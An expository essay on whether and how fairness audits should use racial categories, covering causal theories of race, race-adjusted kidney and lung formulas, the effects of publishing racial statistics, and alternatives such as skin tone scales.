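People who want to keep causal tests have proposed substitutes for race. In 2011 D. James Greiner and Donald Rubin suggested the decision-maker's perception of race, which covers cases of mistaken identity, like the FedEx worker taken for Mexican. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this approach as the predominant view in research on causal inference, and warn that it could help establish or discredit discrimination claims in court.

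Mossé and colleagues reply that perceived race is no easier to separate from everything else. They cite evidence, summarised by Hu, that people who infer someone's race from a name then interpret the person's university, home town and work experience differently. Changing the race that people perceive therefore also changes how they interpret the rest of the résumé.

It isn't clear what counts as a perception in a language model. Tonneau and colleagues prompted their models to infer users' race and found that the inferred race generally predicted the advice better than the race the cue was meant to convey. That supports the perception account. But OLMo 2 never inferred from African American dialect that a user was Black, even though dialect changed its answers more than any other model's. Either OLMo 2 reacted to the wording without classifying the user, or its stated inferences are a poor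 guide to how it works.

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks", a collection of parts such as a name or a neighbourhood. An auditor can't change the whole collection but can change one part. Kohler-Hausmann objects that changing one part may change the others. If auditors flooded a city with résumés from men named Jamal, for example, recruiters might come to think differently about who has that name. Mossé and colleagues think auditors can ignore this problem in small experiments, but that it would matter for a major policy change. A more common problem for auditors is that changing different parts can produce opposite results, as Tonneau and colleagues found. If an effect of any one part counts as discrimination, an auditor who tests enough parts will probably find discrimination.

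Naftali Weinberger's *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* (2022) treats names as signals of race. A false fire alarm can show how people would respond to a fire, because they react to the alarm, and a false name can likewise show how an employer responds to race. This works if a name is evidence of someone's race and not part of it. But to avoid the separability problem completely, Weinberger would have to treat universities, class and social subordination as signals too. Mossé and colleagues think this would reduce race to ancestry and a few superficial features, which they consider a serious drawback. Readers who already hold this "thin" view can accept Weinberger's account without changing their view of race.

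### Race as a summary of other features

Mossé and colleagues' own reply keeps the thick theory but rejects the argument's assumption that race and the features that make it up must appear in the same causal model. They use two models instead. In the bird example, a detailed model contains shades such as crimson, scarlet, cyan and turquoise, a simpler one contains only red and blue, and an alignment assigns each shade to a colour. The simpler model is an accurate summary if every change from a red shade to a blue one has the same effect on the bird, a condition they call causal consistency. If the bird pecked at crimson objects but ignored scarlet ones, "red" would be a poor summary of what it responded to.

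Colour and shade never appear in the same model, so they don't have to be separable. A simple model can likewise use race to summarise the names, ancestry, schooling and social position in a more detailed model. Changing someone's race in the simple model then means changing enough of these features in the detailed one.

An audit adds a second simplification, because an employer sees only what is on the résumé. Mossé and colleagues match each résumé to the race most common among the people who could have sent it. Suppose an auditor varies both the name and the university, using Harvard and Howard, a historically Black university. The callback rates below are made up:

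| Résumé | Most common race | Employer A | Employer B | Employer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg, Harvard | White | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Jamal, Harvard | Black | 8% | 12% | 8% |
| Greg, Howard | Black | 12% | 8% | 8% |
| Jamal, Howard | Black | 8% | 8% | 8% |

If the auditor changes only the name, from Greg to Jamal, employers A and C show a gap of four percentage points and B shows none. If the auditor changes only the university, B and C show the same gap and A appears fair. If the auditor changes both, all three show it.

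Whether B discriminates depends on what race consists of. An auditor with a thin theory of race would probably say that B favours Harvard graduates regardless of race. An auditor who thinks that attending a historically Black university is part of being Black in America could say that B penalises Black applicants. The two universities also differ in selectivity, so a better test would pair universities that recruiters rate equally but whose students differ in race. That wouldn't satisfy everyone, because recruiters' ratings may reflect racial hierarchy.

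Race is an accurate summary of what employer C responds to, since all three changes from a White résumé to a Black one lower the applicant's score by four points. With A and with B, two of the changes lower the score by four points and the third has no effect. An auditor could report the average drop of 2.7 points, but none of the changes has that effect, and the auditor would have to decide that all three deserve equal weight.

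The two-model approach answers the claim that causal models can't represent discrimination at all. Auditors still have to decide which features to include, and Mossé and colleagues don't claim otherwise. That choice can change the conclusion, as the Supreme Court's 2020 ruling on a man fired for being gay shows. Both the majority and the dissenters said they had changed only the employee's sex. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, who would have kept her job, and concluded that the firing was sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, who would also have been fired.

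The auditor must also choose which people to compare. Perhaps few real people named Jamal have the same schooling and work history as the Greg on the matching résumé, so the test may not represent most Black applicants. The test is still informative if those few deserve the same treatment as Greg, but whether they do is a moral judgement. One such comparison may be enough to find discrimination, but concluding that there was none would require checking every comparison that matters morally, as well as stages that a résumé test doesn't cover, such as the interview.

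### Would a different racial order have changed the outcome?

Some critics say that discrimination needs a constitutive explanation, which appeals to what a category is, instead of a causal one. Robin Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and a colleague give the example of Oona, whose parents won't let her watch *Game of Thrones* "because she is a child". The norms attached to childhood explain her parents' decision more than her exact age does.

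Mossé and colleagues think this example contains two causal questions. One is whether Oona could have watched the programme if she had been an adult. The other is whether she could have watched it as a child if childhood had different norms. For race, the first question is whether a person would have been better off as a member of another race, and the second is whether she would have been better off if society had constructed race differently.

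A name swap can test only whether an employer treats applicants differently because of the race their names suggest. Suppose an employer requires an unpaid internship and treats Greg and Jamal identically. The test would find no gap, but more Black applicants might have been able to afford the internship if America's racial order had not left Black families with less wealth. To investigate that, an auditor would need evidence about wealth and about who applied, which a name swap doesn't provide.

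### What can an auditor say?

An auditor can say which feature changed, what happened, and why that feature stands for race. Bertrand and Mullainathan could report that names that people in Chicago associated with Black Americans drew fewer callbacks than names they associated with White Americans. The birth records and the street survey support the link between the names and race. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), an audit of résumé summaries written by language models, similarly uses its race labels as shorthand for what the names signal, not as the applicants' true race.

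For language models, the auditor should also check whether the model connects the cue with race. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues that people really use and reporting each result separately, along with the range, because an average could hide effects in opposite directions. Young and Matthews add that auditors should use several names for each group, because with only one name they can't tell whether a model reacted to Black names in general or to something specific to that name.

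The claim that the software discriminates by race is stronger and needs a further argument about what race includes and which applicants deserve equal treatment. The claim that the software ignores race needs even more support. If a name test finds no gap, an auditor can say that these names made no detectable difference to this system on this task, and can report how large a difference the test could have missed.

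## Do racial labels have effects of their own?

It may be impossible to change a person's race while keeping everything else about her the same, but an auditor can easily change her race label without changing her body, her neighbourhood or the way strangers treat her. If a computer then gives her a different result, the label caused the difference.

A system that uses a person's racial label as an input may treat them differently because of it, and publishing results by race may change what readers think about the groups or about the policy behind the results. Leaving race out could prevent only these effects. Racism damages people's health whether or not anyone records their race, and deleting a column from a spreadsheet won't stop a landlord from discriminating. So only the effects of using and publishing labels matter in deciding whether labels do harm.

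The clearest evidence on use comes from medicine, where two common formulas had race built into their arithmetic.

### One blood sample, two kidney results

Doctors judge how well kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood they filter per minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that comes from muscle. The more creatinine there is in the blood, the worse the kidneys are probably working. In the studies behind the formulas, Black participants had more creatinine on average than other people with the same kidney function. Researchers put this down largely to muscle mass and added a multiplier:

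estimate for a Black patient = 1.159 × estimate for anyone else with the same creatinine, age and sex

Yap, Prysyazhnyuk and colleagues (2021) note in *The Implication of Dropping Race from the MDRD Equation to Estimate GFR* that an older formula used 1.212.

In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis start to earn waiting time for a transplant once their GFR falls below 20. Suppose a woman with one Black and one White parent has an estimated GFR of 18 before any adjustment. She qualifies if her clinic lists her as White, but not if it lists her as Black, because her estimate is then multiplied by 1.159, which raises it to 20.9. She would have to wait until her unadjusted estimate fell below 17.3.

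Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient for Race*, estimated how long such delays lasted. They used records of Americans with kidney disease who identified as Black, 1,616 of whom began the study above the threshold of 20. During the study, 462 of these fell below 20 with the multiplier, and 589 would have without it. The median time to reach the threshold was 13.9 years with the multiplier and 12.0 years without it.

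The delay would have been justified if the multiplier had made the estimates more accurate. For 311 participants with poor kidney function, the team could check this against direct measurements:

| Directly measured GFR | Average error with the multiplier | Average error without it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 25 | 5.1 too high | 1.3 too high |
| 30 to 35 | 3.7 too high | 1.3 too low |
| 40 to 45 | 0.1 too low | 5.9 too low |

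The multiplier worked well for patients with healthier kidneys and badly for those close to needing a transplant. Leaving race out does not guarantee accuracy either. A formula based on a different substance, cystatin C, which had never included race, overestimated these patients' kidney function by 5.6 points on average.

The multiplier may also have distorted what researchers believed about race. Yap and colleagues point out that Black Americans appeared to have less chronic kidney disease than White Americans but more kidney failure. They suggest that the formula may help explain this, since it could make Black patients with early disease appear healthy. When they removed race from the older formula for 327 patients, 54% of those in stage 3b, a moderate to severe stage, moved to the next, more severe stage.

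In 2021 two American kidney organisations recommended a new formula that researchers had refitted without race. The change lowered estimates of kidney function for Black patients and raised them for everyone else. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, objects that 5.51 million White and other non-Black adults are projected to lose a diagnosis of kidney disease. He also argues that the old formula gave Black and non-Black patients with the same measured kidney function the same treatment recommendations. Zelnick and colleagues can't settle that point, because they studied only Black patients.

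The new formula also has a drawback for some Black patients, because it can rule out drugs that are unsafe for people with weak kidneys. In a diabetes clinic, the share of Black patients whose estimate ruled out metformin, a common diabetes drug, rose from 8.0% to 8.4% under the new formula, according to *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations*. This drawback is small, and if the new estimate is right, the change benefits these patients by keeping them off a drug that is unsafe for them.

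### Giving patients their waiting time back

Changing the formula did not restore the years that some people had already lost in the queue. UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* (2023) announced that from 5 January 2023, Black candidates could have their waiting times backdated. Transplant programmes had to search their records for patients who would have qualified sooner without the multiplier.

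Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied the policy's effects. HealthDay (2026) reports that by June 2025, 21,119 candidates had gained a total of 51,061 years, with a median of 1.7 years per candidate. The policy brought Black candidates 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings than the earlier trend predicted. The rate for other candidates did not change significantly.

That last result is surprising, since a kidney that goes to one patient can't go to another. Khazanchi told Oza (2026), in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*, that more kidneys may have become available after the policy began. If so, other patients might still have received fewer transplants than they would have without the policy.

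The policy also worked best for people with complete medical records. To backdate a patient's waiting time, a programme needed an old blood test showing when she would have qualified. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that 104 of one centre's 274 eligible Black patients lacked the necessary laboratory records. Only 109 gained time, one of them 21 years. Jesse Schold, who studied the policy nationally, found that the share of candidates who gained time varied between centres. He told Glasgow (2026), in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List*, that patients with better access to care probably had more old test results.

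All of this required race labels. The formula had delayed patients because of their label, so programmes needed the label to find them, and researchers needed it to check whether the remedy worked. Lapid reports for Reuters that the researchers warn that recent efforts to stop collecting race and ethnicity in the national kidney disease database could leave them unable to monitor unequal access to transplants. The kidney case supports removing race from a formula, but not from the records.

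### A lower standard for healthy lungs

Lung function formulas used race to set the standard for a healthy result. A patient blows into a spirometer, and the doctor compares the volume of air with the amount expected from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. *Race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* explains that older formulas multiplied the expected amount by 0.88 for Black patients and 0.94 for Asian patients.

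Suppose a man blows out 3.0 litres and the unadjusted formula predicts 4.0. His result is 75% of the predicted amount, and doctors have typically treated anything under 80% as a possible sign of disease. If his record lists him as Black, the adjusted formula predicts only 3.52 litres. His result is then 85% of the predicted amount, and his lungs look normal.

Lung-function equations introduced in 2012 replaced the fixed multipliers with separate standards for each racial group, based on measurements of healthy people. But some of those people may have had mild, undiagnosed lung damage. If air pollution had harmed more of the Black participants, the equations would treat that damage as normal for Black people. This would be reification, which means treating a socially constructed category as a fact of nature. It could hide the harm that a fairness audit is meant to find.

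In 2023, the American Thoracic Society recommended a race-neutral version that works roughly like an average of the separate standards. In tests of 8,431 people, the switch raised the share of Black patients with signs of restricted lungs from 26.8% to 37.5% and lowered the share of White patients from 22.6% to 18.0%, according to *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*.

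A worse lung score can help or hurt people depending on how it is used. It can qualify a veteran for disability payments, but it can also disqualify someone from working as a firefighter. National projections suggest that under the new equations, annual disability payments would rise by about $1.1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for White veterans. About 750,000 more Black adults would fail the lung standard for firefighters, though most of them have presumably never considered the job. A low score can also make surgeons less willing to remove a lung tumour, which may spare a frail patient from complications or deny another patient a cure.

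Doctors can check a kidney formula against direct measurements of GFR, but Vyas and Levy (2026) point out in *From Recommendation to Reality* that lung equations have no equivalent check, because the dispute is over how much air a healthy person should be able to blow out. One indirect test is to see what happens to patients whose classification changed. In *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, Vyas and colleagues found that Black patients whom only the race-neutral equations classed as abnormal went on to lose lung function faster, which suggests that the race-specific equations were missing real disease. Other comparisons have found that the two sets of equations predict illness and death about equally well, so the case for the race-neutral ones rests more on whom they misclassify than on overall accuracy.

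### How far has medicine dropped race?

Vyas and Levy report that medical organisations have removed race from at least eight clinical formulas since 2020. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties and institutions moving to do the same. Dozens of tools still include race, according to Oza.

The new kidney formula has spread furthest. The share of laboratories using it rose from 30% in 2022 to 66% in 2023, but adoption was still uneven in October 2026, according to *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026). Drug dosing has also lagged. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations were still urging a nationwide switch to race-free estimates for decisions about medicines.

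Lung testing is further behind. *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation* (Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American lung specialists in early 2024. Of the 63 who answered a question about their laboratory's equation, 34 said it was race-neutral. Nearly all worked in academic hospitals, which tend to adopt new guidelines early. Only about half of those tested correctly said how both the old and the new equations would score a Black and a White patient with otherwise identical details.

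The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended its move to the race-free lung function calculator after about 30% of its laboratories had switched. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*, the department wanted more evidence on disability payments and cancer surgery, and it has questioned the projections for payments. Mass General Brigham, a large Boston hospital group, has gone ahead with the change.

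### What do people conclude from a racial gap?

In these formulas, a racial label can change a patient's care without anyone forming an opinion about race, whereas published statistics can have an effect only through the people who read them.

Hetey and Eberhardt (2014), in *Racial Disparities in Incarceration*, used a real petition to test whether evidence of a racial gap makes people want to close it, as campaigners often assume. California's "three-strikes" law could impose a life sentence for a minor third offence, and in 2012 campaigners were collecting signatures to soften it. At a train station near San Francisco, an experimenter showed 62 White voters a short video of prisoners' mug shots. For some voters, 25% of the prisoners shown were Black, about the share in California's prisons. For others, 45% were Black, about the share among people imprisoned under the three-strikes law.

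Fifteen of the 29 voters who saw fewer Black prisoners signed the petition, compared with only 9 of the 33 who saw more, although voters in both groups generally thought the law was too harsh. The result is fragile, because the difference would not have been statistically significant if one more of those 33 people had signed.

A second experiment, with 164 White New Yorkers, used statistics instead of photographs. Participants read that the state's prisoners were either 40% or 60% Black, then said whether they would have signed a petition against stop-and-frisk, the police practice of stopping and searching people in the street. A third of those who read the lower figure would have signed, compared with 12% of those who read the higher one. The higher figure also made people more worried about crime, and this worry seemed to explain part of the difference.

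Both experiments compared a larger racial gap with a smaller one. No participants saw prison statistics that left race out, so the results can't show that hiding the gap would have won more signatures. Other criminal justice research is mixed. *Structurally unjust*, a study of how people explain racism, cites some work in which evidence of disparities increased support for harsh policies and other work, including Bobo and Johnson (2004), in which it made no difference.

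Explaining the causes of a gap may not solve the problem. Allison Skinner-Dorkenoo and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,505 White Americans during the Covid-19 pandemic. Those who read about the lasting inequalities behind the racial gap in infections and deaths became less afraid of the disease, less sympathetic to people at risk and less supportive of precautions. They may have concluded that Covid-19 mainly endangered other people. Allison Harell and Evan Lieberman found that figures on deaths by race increased support for a strong public health response among White Americans with warm feelings towards Black people, but reduced it among those with colder feelings.

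Readers might also take a gap between racial groups as proof of inborn difference. In *Race Correction and Algorithmic Bias in Atrial Fibrillation Wearable Technologies*, Merid and Volpe (2023) argue that race-adjusted formulas build the idea of biological races into medical practice, but they didn't test what doctors or patients believe. Jo Phelan, Bruce Link and Naumi Feldman tested readers' beliefs in a 2013 experiment with 559 American adults. A news story about a racial difference in genetic risk for heart attacks strengthened belief in basic differences between races about as much as a story that described race itself as genetic. Most statistics on racial gaps don't mention genes, however, so they may not have the same effect.

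These experiments used prison figures, infection rates and news about genes, so they are only indirect evidence about software audits. A high Black share of prisoners may lead some readers to associate Black people with danger. But ProPublica's false positive rates described defendants who had not been arrested again, which points to a fault in the tool. Readers could still draw the wrong conclusion from an audit, especially a medical one. If a report says only that a model predicts illness less accurately for Black patients, some readers will probably assume that Black people's bodies are different.

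### Can a category help to create the group it counts?

Labels can also change the people they describe. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that people, unlike quarks, can learn how others have classified them and respond. They may adopt the label, resist it or organise around it. The group then changes, and officials may have to revise what they say about it. Hacking called this a looping effect. Hanna and colleagues borrow his phrase "making up people" to describe how racial categories came about.

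"Hispanic" is a good example. In the 1960s, most people in the United States who would now be called Hispanic thought of themselves as Mexican American, Puerto Rican or Cuban, with largely separate political organisations. Activists complained that the census undercounted these groups. In 1976 Congress told federal agencies to collect more data on Americans of Spanish origin, and in 1980 the census asked every household about Hispanic origin.

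The sociologist G. Cristina Mora's *Making Hispanics* (2014) describes what activists and Spanish-language broadcasters stood to gain from these changes. Activists could use a national total to demand money and attention that no single group would have received. Broadcasters could offer advertisers one large audience instead of several small ones. Both therefore had reason to encourage people to tick the box, and the resulting numbers gave politicians and companies more reason to treat Hispanics as a group.

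The loop did not replace older identities. When the Pew Research Center surveyed Hispanic adults in 2011, 51% said they most often described themselves by their family's country of origin, and 24% by "Hispanic" or "Latino". It is also hard to tell how much of the change the census caused, because we can't observe what would have happened without the 1980 question. Immigration, a shared language and shared experiences of discrimination might have brought these groups together anyway.

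### Does prison change a person's recorded race?

In another possible feedback loop, a person's circumstances affect their racial label. Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner studied this using the long-running American survey that Saperstein later used to compare measures of race. For about one person in five, the race that interviewers recorded changed at least once over two decades. People who had been in prison, lost their jobs or fallen into poverty were less likely to be recorded as White at the next interview and more likely to be recorded as Black. This held even among people whom interviewers had previously classified the same way. Saperstein and Penner concluded that interviewers' stereotypes about who goes to prison influenced the race they perceived.

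In a 2016 reply, Rory Kramer, Robert DeFina and Lance Hannon argued that measurement error could explain much of this. Made-up numbers show how. Suppose everyone looks clearly Black or clearly White and never changes, but interviewers tick the wrong box 5% of the time. Half of the former prisoners are Black, compared with 10% of everyone else. Now take only the people whom interviewers recorded as White last year:

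| | Actually Black, recorded as White by mistake | Recorded as White again this year |
|---|---|---|
| Former prisoners | 5.0% | 90.5% |
| Everyone else | 0.6% | 94.5% |

Former prisoners seem to have become less White, though nobody's appearance or treatment has changed. A larger share of former prisoners than of other people are Black, so a larger share of those previously recorded as White were recorded that way by mistake. This year's interviewers correct most of those mistakes.

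Saperstein and Penner answered that calling the changes "errors" assumes that each person has one true race. That is a fair point about people whose race strangers often disagree on, but it doesn't rule out recording mistakes. An experiment avoids this problem by varying apparent status at random. Jonathan Freeman and colleagues, including Saperstein and Penner, showed people computer-generated faces with either a business suit or a janitor's uniform. Viewers were more likely to see a face as Black if it was shown with the uniform, mainly when the face was racially ambiguous. Status can therefore affect the race people see, but the survey probably exaggerates how often it does.

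If status also affects the race that officers write down, an audit could exaggerate a disparity. When officers record some men as Black because they have been in prison, they add people with prison records to the Black group. A tool that scores defendants on their records will then appear to treat Black defendants more harshly than it does.

### Do an audit's own labels do harm or good?

The strongest evidence of harm, from the kidney formula, doesn't apply easily to audits. The formula used a patient's label to calculate her result. An auditor normally adds labels after the system has produced its results, so they can't affect anyone's score unless someone later reuses them. An audit also does little to create categories, since it usually copies them from a government form and few job applicants will ever read it, whereas the census question reached every household in the country.

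There is some direct evidence that publishing an audit can do good. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They used skin tone instead of racial labels because the labels were too unstable, as Hanna and colleagues note. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the software again for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The three companies named in the first audit had all released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

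Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so they couldn't compare those companies' rates of improvement with those of the three named companies. The three might also have improved their software without the publicity. But an overall error rate would have hidden how badly the software did on images of darker-skinned women, so the companies would have had much less reason to improve it for that group.

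The case that an audit's labels do good is therefore moderately strong where a company can fix the fault and has a reputation to protect. Evidence that they do harm comes mostly from experiments on other topics, and the most worrying of these, on prisons, had small samples. Researchers could test the effects directly and cheaply by showing people the same audit with overall results only, with results by race, or with results by race and an explanation of the gap. They could then ask these readers whether the software should stay in use and whether they think the races differ by nature.

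## Should audits drop race categories or replace them?

Some critics want auditors to stop sorting people by race. Others would still compare groups but define them by something else, such as skin tone. Neither position requires philosophical eliminativism, since someone can object to racial categories in audits and still talk about race elsewhere.

### The case for dropping the categories

The Supreme Court (2023) made the best-known legal attack on the categories when it ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Both universities tracked the make-up of their classes by six categories: Asian, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, Hispanic, White, African-American and Native American. The court called "Asian" overbroad, because a university that counted only Asians could admit many East Asian students and hardly any South Asians without noticing.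 It called "Hispanic" arbitrary or undefined. When asked how North Carolina classified applicants from Jordan, Iraq, Iran and Egypt, its lawyer did not know. The court added that universities using these categories would apparently prefer a class that was 15% Mexican to one that was 10% students from several Latin American countries, which seems at odds with the goal of diversity.

The Trump administration now uses this reasoning to argue against collecting race data. In its July 2026 proposal to end employers' race and sex reports, the EEOC quoted the court and added examples from its own forms. The commission originally told employers to judge race by looking at people and discouraged them from asking, but since 2005 it has preferred employees' own answers. Some of its instructions from 1973 and 1974 counted people with origins in the Indian subcontinent as White. The commission also argues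 that an employer using fixed categories to compare Asian with White staff won't see a manager favouring Koreans over Indians, and that an employer whose figures look balanced may wrongly conclude that it has obeyed the law.

Counting by race may also help to sustain race as a social category. Benthall and Haynes argue that American civil rights law reified the same categories that segregation had used, and that even fair uses of racial data reify them. The Supreme Court objected that universities' race-conscious admissions programmes had no logical end point. New York City's yearly hiring audits have no end point either, so applicants could still be reporting their race in the same categories long after race had stopped affecting who gets hired.

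The data can also be used later for purposes other than the one people supplied it for. Americans answered the 1940 census under a promise of confidentiality. In 1942 Congress suspended that protection, and the Census Bureau gave the army small-area counts of Japanese Americans, which helped the army remove them from the West Coast. The researchers William Seltzer and Margo Anderson later documented that in 1943 the bureau also gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. A company that holds race data for audits can change its privacy policy much more easily than Congress can change a law.

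### Risks to individuals and communities

Andrus and Villeneuve describe the risks of collecting demographic data specifically for fairness work. The most obvious risk to individuals is that anyone who obtains the labels can use them to discriminate. Removing names may not protect people if other details still identify them. Officials can also infer things that a company never recorded, such as immigration status, from a person's country of birth, language and contacts. People who fear this may change how they behave on a platform.

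Another risk is that data collected for one purpose will be used for another. The US government developed a tool called PATTERN in 2019 to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide their rehabilitation. In March 2020, officials directed the Bureau of Prisons to use it in choosing whom to send home during the pandemic, though nobody had collected the data for that decision. Wrong or ill-fitting labels can also cause harm, because a person may feel rejected when a form has no category that fits her.

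Some of the harms affect whole communities, including members who never gave anyone their data. A company that has learned how some members of a group behave can start treating others who behave similarly as members too. Institutions can also use requests for fairness data to justify more surveillance of people they already watch closely. Even well-meant comparisons can lead readers to blame a group for the way others treat it, which Andrus and Villeneuve describe as the risk of studying race instead of racism.

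The organisation that holds the data also usually decides what counts as fair. Insurers, for example, defended charging some groups more by calling it "actuarial fairness". An employer could collect applicants' race, choose the measure on which its hiring tool looks best and publish only that. The applicants would bear the privacy risk without getting a better chance of a job. Sometimes the greater harm comes from using the system at all, and debating its error rates distracts from that.

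Andrus and Villeneuve do not rule out collecting the data, and they discuss several ways to protect it. One is k-anonymity, which ensures that at least k people share each combination of details in a dataset. If five people share a postcode and an age band, an intruder can't tell which of them a row describes. But if all five are Black, the intruder still learns their race, so another method, p-sensitivity, alters some entries to prevent this. Encryption, which LinkedIn uses in its audits, is another protection.

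These methods conceal people's answers but give them no say over the categories or the use of the results. Andrus and Villeneuve therefore favour data trusts, in which an independent trustee manages the data, and data cooperatives, whose members pool their data for mutual benefit. Some Indigenous tribes have collected their own data to challenge outsiders' "blood quantum" rules about who belongs. Andrus and Villeneuve recognise that most companies have little reason to give up this much control unless someone makes them.

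### An arbitrary category can still predict treatment

People can treat one another differently based on an arbitrary category. Suppose a recruiter dislikes surnames from the second half of the alphabet. He interviews 50 of 100 applicants with surnames from A to M, but only 25 of 100 from N to Z. The division has no basis in biology, but an auditor who doesn't record initials can see only that he interviewed 75 of 200 applicants, and can't find the gap between the two groups.

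The auditor's categories do have to resemble the ones that affect decisions. If the recruiter dislikes names from S onward, comparing the two halves of the alphabet will understate the gap. The Supreme Court's complaint about "Asian" points to this kind of problem, and the remedy is a better list of categories. The commission's example of Koreans and Indians also supports more detailed categories, because nobody could compare the two groups without any categories.

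Under the test called strict scrutiny, a government may classify people by race only if doing so is necessary to achieve a compelling purpose. The court found the universities' categories a poor means of achieving diversity, but it didn't decide whether similar categories are a good means of detecting discrimination. It also accepted that remedying "specific, identified instances of past discrimination" can justify government action based on race.

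Lawyers can still read the ruling broadly. Bernstein (2023), in *Students for Fair Admissions and the End of Racial Classification*, takes it to mean that the federal categories are too arbitrary to be constitutional, and expects people to use it against other race-based policies. The commission argues that making employers sort staff by race is itself a racial classification, and too sweeping because many of those employers face no relevant complaint. But in *Morales v. Daley* (2000), a federal court in Texas upheld the census questions on race, distinguishing between collecting racial data and using race to decide how to treat people.

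The commission's own plans weaken its argument that the categories are arbitrary. Under the Trump administration's proposal, it could still ask a particular employer for relevant records when investigating a complaint, and it says it will often need information about employees' protected characteristics. If the categories were too arbitrary to reveal discrimination, they would be useless in those investigations too. The commission's better argument is that it should collect less data, and only when it has a reason.

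Even people who think diversity programmes discriminate against White workers need racial comparisons to show it. David Cohen, who runs a consulting firm, says in Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Plan to Cut Race, Sex Reports Carries Downsides for Agency* that the EEOC's race and sex reports are a powerful tool for investigating both traditional discrimination and discriminatory diversity programmes. LDF (2026), a civil rights organisation, notes that the reports may show people of colour consistently clustered in less senior jobs.

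### How a race comparison exposed a faulty measure of need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan, is one of the clearest examples of what labels can reveal. It examines software that American health systems used to select patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and other staff. The software did not use race as an input. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the hospital in the study automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of predicted costs.

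The researchers compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified only as White. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the software looked fair by that measure. But at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Among equally ill patients, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year. Spending was therefore a biased measure of need, even though the software predicted it fairly well.

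To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill near the cut-off. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, so 288 of every 1,000 places in the programme would have gone to different people.

An auditor without race labels could have compared costs with illness across all patients and found that cost is an imperfect guide to need. But the differences might have looked like random noise. Comparing patients by race showed that the errors consistently disadvantaged an identifiable group. Race labels alone weren't enough, though, since comparing only costs by race would have made the software look unbiased.

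The researchers counted anyone who identified as Black as Black, whatever other races that person reported. This rule was a convention, as any rule for assigning race labels would be. They needed the labels to find the bias, but the fix didn't use race as an input. With the manufacturer, they trained a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84%.

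### Does "constructed" mean "should not be measured"?

The fact that people constructed race isn't enough to show that auditors shouldn't measure it. Unemployment, debt and citizenship don't exist in nature either, and we still count them. Race also has effects worth measuring, as employers' responses to Black-sounding names show.

The argument for dropping race categories would work if recording race for a particular purpose did more harm than good. Sometimes it does, but that depends much less on whether race is constructed than on who holds the data and what they do with it. HIV status is a biological fact, and a list of people's HIV status can still be too dangerous to keep. The fact that race is constructed matters mainly because readers may mistake it for a natural category, which is only one of the harms to weigh.

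The fact that race affects people's lives also isn't enough to show that every company should record it. A firm that can't change its hiring software and keeps applicants' race in an unprotected spreadsheet is taking a risk for little likely benefit. The case for collecting labels is much stronger when, as with the care-management software, an auditor can investigate a plausible fault and someone can correct it.

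### What can skin tone scales detect?

Buolamwini and Gebru audited gender-guessing software in *Gender Shades*, using images of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They classified each face's skin on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, then divided the types into lighter and darker halves. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

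The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised his scale in the 1970s to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. It originally covered only white skin, and the types for brown and black skin came later. The sociologist Ellis Monk developed a ten-point alternative to represent a wider range of tones, and Google released it in 2022.

Ratings on a finer scale still depend on who does the rating. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023), Candice Schumann and colleagues tested Monk's scale with professional photographers and a larger group of trained annotators. The annotators could reliably match an expert's ratings, even in difficult conditions, but those from different parts of the world used the scale in systematically different ways. The researchers recommend having several people from varied backgrounds rate each image.

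Software can avoid disagreements between raters by calculating an angle from the colour of the pixels:

skin tone angle = arctan((L − 50) ÷ b)

Here L is lightness, from 0 to 100, and b is yellowness. A higher angle means lighter skin. If a well-lit photograph gives L = 65 and b = 18, the angle is about 40 degrees. If dimmer light reduces L to 55, the angle falls to about 16 degrees, which moves the same person from "intermediate" to "tan" under common cut-offs.

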